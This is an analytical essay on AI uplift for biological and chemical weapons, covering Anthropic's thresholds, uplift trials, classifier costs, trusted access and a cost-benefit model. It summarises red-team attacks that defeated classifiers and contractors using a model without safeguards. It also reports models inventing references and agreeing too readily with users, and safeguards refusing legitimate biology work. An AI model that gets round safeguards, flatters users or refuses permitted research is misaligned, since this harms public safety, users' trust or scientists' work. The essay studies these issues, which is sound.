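Opus 4 scored seven points below the threshold for stronger safeguards, about half the stated margin. If the margin describes the uncertainty in the average, the true score could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, and Anthropic could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4 would have stayed well below the threshold even at the top of its range. The report does not give the number of participants or explain what the ± figures mean, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap between the two models was due to chance.

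The ratio of 2.53 compares marks for written plans, and a plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, which could be enough to make a real attempt fail. But a real attacker could go back to the model after something failed, which nobody could do in a two-day exercise on paper.

The results suggest that models had improved. A 2023 experiment of similar design found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with chatbots and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic considers its own later result a clearer warning sign, but calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for a real attempt.

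### The laboratory trial

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The company saw no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without the model. A pilot with eight people could detect only an enormous effect, so Anthropic helped pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

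Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received only safety training and, before the trial, four hours of training in how to use AI models. Each task came with an objective but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

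The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

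That measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the AI models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

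The trial is still informative about Righetti's scenario. The published counts give a rough 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not produce the ten-point gain he assumed, at least on these tasks and over eight weeks, whereas his test would have lasted three months.

### Signs of a smaller effect

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model to use more than the nine complete successes. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even a reduced chance of success, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

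The same statistical model estimates the gain for the whole core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 1.42 figure by itself for each stage of an attack, which would give about 2.9 for three stages. Analyses designed after the fact are also weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance, since researchers can try several and may prefer the more interesting one. Hong and colleagues tried several models and found the pooled estimates broadly consistent.

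The AI group also had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in a routine laboratory skill, at which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference was not quite statistically significant in the full group, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group had reached each step in all but one case. This lead could matter in a longer project, because someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen. But AI could also help people start and still leave them stuck at the same point as everyone else.

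As the weeks went by, participants with AI lowered their opinion of how much it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Hong and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high scores on question sets. Novices may be unable to recognise wrong answers, or they may not know how to get good answers from a model. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But in the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better than others, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

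The trial could also overstate or understate the chance of success in a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process, so their success rate is probably too high for a real setting. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks of half days. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

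### Rulings without proof

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial had begun, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Opus 4, including classifiers and better security against theft. The company had not found that Opus 4 could enable a novice to make a weapon. It describes the step as precautionary, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give such help. It judged that it could rule this out for Sonnet 4, which stayed under lighter protections.

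OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biological and chemical capability, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The trial offers a partial check on Anthropic's decision, because Opus 4 was among the models participants could use. Participants with access to the models completed the core sequence no more often than the control group did, which suggests that Opus 4 may not have met the threshold. But the trial was too small to establish that, and its results appeared nine months after the model's release. A company that insisted on proof would have had to delay the model for nine months or release it with weaker protections without knowing whether they were enough.

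A developer that protects every strong model as a precaution has less reason to find out how dangerous each one is. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for any model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserves its expensive planning trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. This is a sensible use of money, but it meant that in February 2026 the company had no planning trial results for Opus 4.6 and reported those for Opus 4 instead. Under this approach, a model that barely meets a threshold gets the same label as one that far exceeds it, although the second may need much stronger safeguards.

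### From "cannot rule out" to "likely"

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the CB-1 threshold. It reported "high uncertainty" about this because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical skill matters, and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

The vagueness of "significantly help" in CB-1 adds uncertainty that more data wouldn't resolve. If the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory trial were exactly right, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to a little over 9%. One reasonable person could call that significant because it would apply to a very large number of people, and another could disagree because more than 90% of novices would still fail.

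Anthropic took a firmer position on its later models. According to *CB Threat Models*, it considered Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the CB-1 threshold because the model could provide specific information that saved even experts substantial time. In June 2026, Anthropic said it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it below CB-2. It has treated the later Mythos 5.1 the same way.

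"Treating" a model as having a capability is still weaker than demonstrating that it does. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The practical consequences were still large. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all questions about biology when it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5.

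### How Anthropic ruled on novel weapons

The evidence on CB-2 varied by type of test. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions that required creative biological design, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. The model also passed the higher of two thresholds on three of six computational tasks. Anthropic calls the creative design questions a weak signal because nobody knows what score would indicate a real danger.

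Tests with people gave different results. In one trial, PhD-level specialists used the model to work out a difficult laboratory procedure, and their answers still averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous ability. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce original ideas. It also invented references, gave overconfident answers, agreed too readily with the user, and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

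Anthropic gave more weight to the tests with people and concluded that Opus 4.6 was below CB-2. That weighting seems right, given how badly question sets predicted success in the laboratory trial, but it makes the decision depend on a small number of specialists. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably did not cross CB-2, but noted that the specialist assessments may have involved fewer than ten people. They also thought one automated test might have underestimated the model, because they calculated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources.

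The same reviewers objected that Anthropic had not asked any outside organisation to check its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although it had done so for other risks. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report. The trust did not use this power for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

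### What the risk ratings depend on

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The risk was higher for novel weapons, even though its models had not met that threshold, because the two ratings rest on different arguments. For known weapons, Anthropic accepted that its best models might be able to help and relied on safeguards to prevent it. For novel weapons, it relied mainly on the models' lack of ability, and it had not extended its classifiers to every relevant use.

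If a later model reaches CB-2, that second argument will no longer hold. Anthropic could then extend its restrictions, but it warned that covering every relevant use could seriously slow beneficial life-science research. It was unsure whether any set of restrictions could reduce the risk to a very low level and still do more good than harm.

The rating for known weapons depends on safeguards working. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers were therefore still not running on contractors' chats when the company issued its February rating. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and an unfiltered chat is not necessarily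 dangerous. But anyone who estimates how much of the expected harm a safeguard prevents should check that the safeguard was running.

### Whether Anthropic should have changed CB-2

The CB-2 wording that Anthropic replaced in May 2026 set a low threshold if read literally, because a model only had to "significantly help" a capable team. The specialists who tested Opus 4.6 called it a "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, and many other models can search scientific papers and suggest ideas. If faster research counts as significant help, the old wording might have applied to many models that could not come close to designing a new weapon. A developer would then have to protect all of them at great expense or quietly ignore its own threshold.

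The current standard is whether a model can replace a leading specialist. This is easier to test, because testers can compare the model's work with a leading specialist's. It also focuses on the obstacle that Anthropic believes matters most.

Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model could make a team more dangerous without replacing its leading specialist.

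He is more concerned about when companies change their rules. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Companies are under pressure to release models, and people under pressure easily find reasons to justify what they want to do. He thinks companies should be able to change thresholds, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid setting strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is approaching. He also says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

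His concern applies to an actual decision. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2. That wording is very close to "significantly help", the phrase the company had just removed. Under the old wording, the decision would have depended largely on whether the resulting weapon could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19.

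This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to fit the model, since the revision also lowered the amount of damage required, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But outsiders can't easily tell a genuine clarification from a convenient one. Anthropic could have helped by publishing whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold under each wording. With little extra work, it could do the same for every model released in the year after a change, so readers could see whether the new wording altered any decision.

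### How little of the testing concerns chemistry

Almost all of Anthropic's published evidence concerns biology, although its thresholds also cover chemical weapons. The February report lists 12 types of evidence, five for known weapons and seven for novel ones, and all 12 concern biology. The report states that Opus 4.6 has high levels of knowledge in both biology and chemistry, but it gives no chemistry score.

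Anthropic says it gives priority to biological weapons that could cause a pandemic because an attacker using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and the authorities would have chances to detect the campaign before then. This is close to Karnofsky's argument about small attacks, and it is a good reason to spend most of the testing budget on biology. But it is an argument about how much damage chemical weapons could do, not about how much a model would help someone make one.

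The argument also depends on the definition of catastrophe. A single chemical attack could exceed California's 50-person threshold, so detecting the attacker before a second attack might not prevent a catastrophe under that definition.

By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was also asking specialists about chemical weapons, but only three gave feedback on how much the model could help. If each had an independent 20% chance of noticing a serious ability, all three would miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Even at 50% each, they would all miss it one time in eight. Their judgement is better than none, but it can't support as much confidence as a larger set of tests.

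The planning trials and the laboratory trial would be more useful templates for chemical uplift tests because they compare people with and without AI, but none of their tasks involved chemical weapons. Analysts estimating the expected harm from AI-assisted chemical attacks therefore have no measured uplift to use. They can't substitute the biological figure of 1.4, because it comes from different tasks that require different skills.

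## What safeguards cost and how much misuse they prevent

When a developer decides that a model might be dangerous, the restrictions apply even if the suspicion is wrong. Most users never notice them, but a virologist or toxicologist may lose access to the best model available.

### Who pays for each restriction

| Restriction | What the developer does | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
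| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Users whose harmless questions look dangerous |
| Classifiers | Scans prompts and answers and blocks some of them | The same users, and the developer, which pays for extra computing |
| Account checks | Monitors use, keeps records and removes repeat offenders | Customers with confidential data |
| Trusted access | Vets applicants and lifts some restrictions for them | Applicants, who have to wait, and people who do not qualify |
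| Protection of the parameters | Limits which staff and systems can reach them | The developer, through security spending and slower research |
| Delay | Holds the model back | Every user, including those with no interest in biology |

Delaying a release is the least selective of these safeguards. Anthropic says it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. If biology accounted for 5% of the model's value to users (an invented figure), a delay would deprive users of 20 times as much value as blocking biology for the same period. But a developer earns nothing from an unreleased model, so a delay gives it a stronger reason to improve the safeguards quickly.

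Record-keeping is a drawback of some safeguards because a drug company with an unpublished compound, for example, has good reason not to let an AI developer store its questions. Anthropic's scheme for cybersecurity professionals generally requires customers to accept data retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned alternative in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

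### What the classifiers cost to run

Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so another sample could easily have given a noticeably different rate. The system also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a flag rate of only 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything and counted how often it would have intervened.

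It is cheaper because it works in two stages. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second look, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. In an intermediate version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic:

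*Relative cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43*

Two-stage checking used about 43% of the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything. The final version has a first stage that needs even less compute, a "probe" that reads signals the model already produces as it writes an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold total reduction in computing compared with a single-classifier design, which used about 50% more than the previous generation. If 23.7% is a fair estimate of the previous generation's extra computing, the figure is now roughly 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9%. An increase that small is a poor argument against classifiers, and the wrongly blocked requests matter much more.

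### Why a low error rate can still be a problem

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and its classifier blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. Suppose also that one exchange in a million comes from someone planning an attack, which is probably far too high, and that the classifier catches 95% of those. It then blocks 95 dangerous exchanges and about 49,900 harmless ones each day, so fewer than one block in 500 is correct.

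The mistaken blocks also fall on a small group, so the average rate over all users can look negligible while biologists find the model unreliable. If life scientists account for 1% of all exchanges and receive every mistaken block, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of their exchanges are blocked. A scientist who asks 40 questions a day would be blocked twice a day on average. An automated task with 20 steps would be blocked at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the blocks are independent.

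Fable 5 had a much broader classifier than the one behind the 0.05% figure. When the model launched in June 2026, it drew a quick backlash from users who learned that the system rerouted some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Harmless requests set off the safeguards, and some sessions stopped mid-task, The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports. Rerouting is a milder restriction than refusal because the user still gets an answer, but the user loses the difference in quality between the two models.

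On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that cut these biology reroutings by about 85% in its own tests. The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so a drug designer might have noticed no improvement. The company acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

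Anthropic uses captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, to show how useful and harmful work overlap. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about isolating toxins would also block the kind of questions those scientists needed to ask.

Putting a dollar cost on a block rate requires an estimate of how much work the blocks prevent. If, hypothetically, 50,000 researchers each produced work worth $200,000 a year and lost 5% of it, the loss would be $500 million a year. The real figure could be much lower if the weaker model is nearly as good for most tasks, or higher if the blocked questions are the ones that lead to new medicines.

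### What the benchmarks of over-refusal found

Developers compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless questions, but *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that their claims about scientific work "rest on no shared evidence base". The benchmark tests 19 models from American, European and Asian providers on research questions built from public databases, some about ordinary drug targets and others about proteins linked to pathogens.

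According to the paper's subtitle, ranking models by their refusal rate is misleading. For example, two models could be asked the same 100 questions, 20 of them dangerous, and each refuse 20. If the first refuses exactly the dangerous questions and the second refuses 20 harmless ones, their refusal rates are the same, even though the first makes no mistakes and the second answers every dangerous question.

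*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software through which it carries out tasks. They refused a significant share of routine research tasks but failed to recognise many of the concealed threats the testers included. The paper's explanation is that models react more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it. If so, making a model more cautious in general would mostly add refusals of harmless work.

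*BioTIER* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous biological questions handled as the benchmark required varied by more than 90 percentage points, while most models answered the large majority of harmless ones. Models could be stricter on high-risk questions without refusing more questions elsewhere in biology. These findings are compatible with those of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, because single questions are easier to judge than long tasks with research data attached. They suggest that a developer can protect against plainly dangerous questions while refusing few legitimate requests, but that such refusals increase as it tries to cover professional research.

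### Trusted access

Much of the remaining burden on legitimate users would disappear if developers could identify them, which the trusted access schemes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are meant to do. In 2025, OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research with GPT-5, for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Access to the most capable models has come slowly. At the end of August, Anthropic still limited most biologists and chemists to Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. It had, however, enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government for access to Mythos-class models. In September, it expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon".

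Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience in June that drug companies already handle dangerous biological material under their own rules, and that AI developers could build on those rules, The Irish Times reports. This would spare large companies a lot of duplicated vetting, but it would help less when a scientist's employer has no such rules.

Anthropic has published a test of access tiers for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, the company made 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations with its Opus 5.5 model under each of three settings. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. For users approved for defensive work, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. For approved teams that test systems by attacking them, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Approval can therefore restore almost all of a model's ability in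 a restricted subject or very little, depending on the tier. A biological scheme could likewise give a hospital much less access than a vaccine laboratory.

People without a recognised institution behind them are the most likely to miss out. Individual researchers cannot currently join the cyber scheme's attack-testing tier. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists is a separate offer and lifts no biology restrictions. Applicants must be principal investigators or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, and they can then add members of their laboratory. If developers verify biologists in the same way, independent scientists, founders of very small companies and researchers in countries where the developer offers no service will find it hard to qualify.

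Admitting more people also adds some risk. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 would-be attackers per million biology PhDs a year, a pool of 100,000 scientists would include one every 33 years, before vetting excludes anyone. That is low enough to favour generous access for individuals, but the rate does not apply to scientists who work for a state weapons programme.

### How much misuse the safeguards prevent

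A safeguard can work perfectly inside one product and still prevent little harm, because the attacker may use something else. Roughly,

*Share of AI-assisted harm prevented = share of attackers who rely on the restricted model × share of those it stops × share who then find no substitute*

With invented values of 60%, 90% and 50%, the result is 27%. Raising the middle value to 99% would be a great technical achievement, but it would increase the result only to about 30%.

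Nearly all the published evidence concerns that middle value. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack their system for more than 1,700 hours. No single method got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the previous generation and five in 569,000 queries to the intermediate two-stage version, about half the rate. But experts outside the reward programme defeated that intermediate version completely, with substantial effort.

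A company's own tests may also make the system look stronger than it is. Mowshowitz, commenting on Anthropic's August risk report, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new weaknesses than the company's other sources. Even so, these tests are more reassuring about novices than about capable teams, because someone who needs a chatbot to explain basic laboratory work is less likely to have a professional tester's skills or patience.

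Testing hours and the cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) can't be used to calculate the share of real attackers stopped, because nobody knows how many the company missed. Catching 20 dangerous users would mean stopping 95% of them if the company missed one, but 10% if it missed 180.

Developers could estimate how many suspicious users they miss by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to count. Suppose a classifier finds 60 suspicious users, a separate human review finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The review found 40% of the classifier's 60 users, so it probably found about 40% of all suspicious users, which would put the total at about 100. The two methods together found 76, so they missed about 24. The estimate will be too low if both methods overlook the same well-disguised users, but it would still be more useful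 than a list of the users the developer caught.

*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told Time in 2025 it wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" cases, rather than prevent all misuse. This is a sensible way to limit wrongly blocked requests. It also means that safeguards could prevent a small share of all misuse and still prevent most of the expected harm.

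### The contractor conversations

A classifier also cannot prevent misuse in traffic it does not check. The 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 came from about 50,000 people who supplied human feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers described in CB-1. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

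After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the rest came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses.

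Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible, but the review leaves some doubt. If staff read 30 of 378 transcripts and found nothing, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations.

The group of 50,000 people who went without the classifiers for 11 months is too small to show that the classifiers are unnecessary. Even at the rate Righetti assumes for science graduates in his AI scenario, 0.06 would-be attackers per million people a year, the group would contain about 0.003 over the period. The review would almost certainly have found none, however dangerous the models were.

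The disclosure is more useful for judging how far to trust a company's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the contractor platforms. Mowshowitz agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

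A second incident supports this. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models and had been able to use Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it had to be told by an outsider. If a classifier stopped 90% of misuse in tests but 5% of dangerous traffic never reached it, it would stop about 86% of misuse in practice (0.95 × 90%).

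### The open-weight objection

Critics of these restrictions argue that attackers will use open-weight models instead, so the restrictions will hurt only honest scientists. Guerra's tests at RAND support this argument, since they found several open models quite comparable to frontier ones. A strict developer also cannot control what its less careful competitors offer, and *BioTIER* found that most of the 52 models it tested gave substantive answers to at least some dangerous questions.

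How much this weakens the case for restriction depends on how far behind the open models are. In late 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. That estimate is old for this field, and it covers general ability, which may be a poor guide to ability in biology. The lag can also grow suddenly. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several ordinary releases, so an open model close behind Opus 4.6 could have been far behind Mythos Preview.

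Even a short delay can be valuable if the ability is dangerous enough. In Righetti's AI scenario, an unprotected model adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If restrictions worked perfectly until an open model caught up, a three-month lag would prevent about 3,000 of those deaths, and a one-year lag would prevent all 12,000. Governments and suppliers could also use the time to strengthen other defences.

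Delay is a weaker argument for keeping a restriction indefinitely. Once open models have the same ability, blocking it in a commercial model prevents little further harm but still hinders scientists. Developers should review each restriction when open models catch up, and either lift it or explain what it still achieves. They could reasonably keep it if attackers find open models much harder to use, since a beginner may not have the necessary computers or know how to set up the software.

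Restrictions on commercial models may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models. Competitors sometimes train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and the copy may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's August report treats unauthorised distillation as a risk for this reason. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers also prevents competitors from training on them.

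If open models really are as good, as the objection claims, restrictions also do less damage to research, because a biologist whom Claude refuses can use an open model and lose little. Someone who argues that restrictions are useless because good substitutes exist therefore cannot also claim that they do enormous damage to research. Restrictions prevent the most misuse and hinder research the most when the restricted model is well ahead of the others.

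### Controls outside the model

Some protections work no matter which model an attacker uses. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening covers someone who learned from a textbook or an open-weight model as well as someone who used a commercial chatbot. A false alarm delays one order but does not stop a student from asking a question about viruses.

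Screening is probably cheaper than restricting AI models because it involves checking far fewer transactions. It covers only attacks that require an order from a participating supplier, so it works best if all suppliers take part.

If screening and model restrictions work independently, the combined share of attacks prevented is

*1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

where *a* and *b* are the shares that each would prevent alone. If model restrictions would stop 50% and screening 60%, together they stop 80%. But restrictions then add only 20 percentage points to what screening already achieves, when on their own they would have added 50. Good screening therefore makes an expensive AI restriction harder to justify. A developer that calculates the benefit of its classifier as though no other defence existed will overestimate it.

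Defences against the effects of an attack, such as the quick treatment Kaufmann and colleagues studied, help whether or not AI was involved. Vaccines and early outbreak detection also protect people from natural disease, so governments can justify much of their cost without knowing how likely an attack is.

DNA screening offers little protection against chemical weapons. The nearest equivalents are checks by suppliers and the controls on certain chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention and national laws. An analyst needs to estimate separately how well these work before deciding what a restriction on chemistry questions would add.

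### Why chemistry and virology have different costs

Virology is a small profession, and most virologists work in universities, companies, hospitals or public laboratories that can vouch for them, which makes trusted access fairly practical. The work that safeguards block may still be very valuable, because developing a vaccine can require growing the virus it protects against.

Chemistry is part of many more jobs. Farmers ask about pesticides, factory managers ask about toxic gases, and doctors ask how to treat poisoning. Chemical weapons are also closely connected with medicine. Research on mustard gas, for example, led to the first chemotherapy drug. A classifier that blocked everything related to toxic chemicals would affect a large, scattered group of people, many of whom would never think to apply for trusted access.

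As an example with invented numbers, suppose a broad virology block affects 20,000 professionals and trusted access covers 80% of them, while a broad chemistry block affects a million and trusted access covers 20%. That leaves 4,000 people without access in virology and 800,000 in chemistry. For the total losses to be equal, the average loss per person would have to be 200 times as large in virology.

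A narrower classifier might reverse this. International rules already list particular chemicals of concern, and a developer could focus on blocking help with making those. A narrow line is harder to draw in virology, because scientists often use the same methods for harmless and dangerous viruses. How much harmless work a safeguard blocks depends heavily on exactly what the developer restricts, and "chemistry" is too broad a category to determine that.

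The available measurements do not separate chemical safeguards from biological ones. *RefusalBench*, *BioSecBench-Refusal* and *BioTIER* all concern biology. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested had rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 0.05% rate applies to all four combined. Anthropic could isolate the effect of the chemical rules by running the same system silently on the same traffic with and without them, and counting the additional exchanges flagged.

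## How the choice of weapon categories changes the cost-benefit result

Until someone makes that measurement, an analyst has to guess what restrictions on chemistry cost. Even a rough guess is enough to show how much the result depends on the weapons involved. The illustrative calculation below applies one safeguard, with fixed cost and effectiveness, first to epidemics and then to chemical attacks.

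### The same safeguard applied to two categories

In Righetti's AI scenario, a model without safeguards adds about $100 billion a year in expected harm from epidemics. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of that harm and costs $500 million a year in lost research. The $500 million is the invented figure from the earlier example of 50,000 researchers.

*Net value = $100 billion × 0.5 − $0.5 billion = $49.5 billion a year*

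The safeguard prevents $50 billion of harm, 100 times what it costs. It would still break even if the total harm without it were $1 billion a year, a hundredth of Righetti's estimate.

Suppose AI leads to one extra chemical attack every ten years and each attack kills 100 people, for an average of ten deaths a year. Righetti's totals of $100 billion and 12,000 deaths work out to about $8.3 million per death (he uses $8.75 million and rounds the total down), so the added harm is about $83 million a year.

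*Net value = $83 million × 0.5 − $500 million = −$458 million a year*

The same safeguard would now prevent harm worth only a sixth of its cost, even if it stopped every one of these attacks.

To break even, the safeguard needs at least $1 billion a year of added harm to work on, which is 120 expected deaths a year. The number of extra attacks this requires depends on how many people each one kills:

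| Deaths per attack | Extra attacks needed for the safeguard to break even |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 a year |
| 1,000 | One every 8 years |
| 10,000 | One every 83 years |
| 130,000 | One every 1,100 years |
| 2.5 million | One every 21,000 years |

An attack that kills 100 people would be about seven times as deadly as the one in Tokyo. AI would have to cause more than one such attack a year to justify the safeguard, and 120 a year to match the epidemic category.

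The row for 130,000 deaths uses the lower estimate from the 1993 study of an anthrax attack on Washington. Righetti thinks biological weapons other than pandemic pathogens can hardly reach the scale of a pandemic, but he calls mass anthrax attacks a notable exception. He thinks only groups with moderate resources could carry one out. If AI raised the yearly chance of such an attack by even 0.1 percentage points, the safeguard would be worth its cost. Nobody has published an estimate of that increase, so whether to restrict help with non-transmissible pathogens remains an open question, even though the anthrax letters killed few people.

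### Which inputs reverse the result

The table shows the safeguard's net value per year when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Epidemics | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$49.5 billion | −$458 million |
| A tenth as many deaths per attack | +$4.5 billion | −$496 million |
| Ten times as many deaths per attack | +$499.5 billion | −$83 million |
| Attacks a twentieth as likely | +$2 billion | −$498 million |
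| Attacks 20 times as likely | +$999.5 billion | +$333 million |
| 5% of the harm prevented | +$4.5 billion | −$496 million |
| All of the harm prevented | +$99.5 billion | −$417 million |
| Safeguard costs $20 million | +$50 billion | +$22 million |
| Safeguard costs $60 billion | −$10 billion | −$60 billion |

For epidemics, only an enormous increase in cost reverses the result. The tenfold changes in deaths correspond to Righetti's range for the added harm, from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the safeguard is worthwhile at both ends. For chemical attacks, the result reverses if attacks become much more common or the safeguard becomes much cheaper, but not if the safeguard only becomes more effective.

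But several inputs could be wrong at once. If the added harm from epidemics is $10 billion and the safeguard prevents only 5% of it, perhaps because attackers switch to open-weight models, the benefit just covers the safeguard's $500 million cost. If the safeguard also costs $5 billion instead, society loses $4.5 billion a year.

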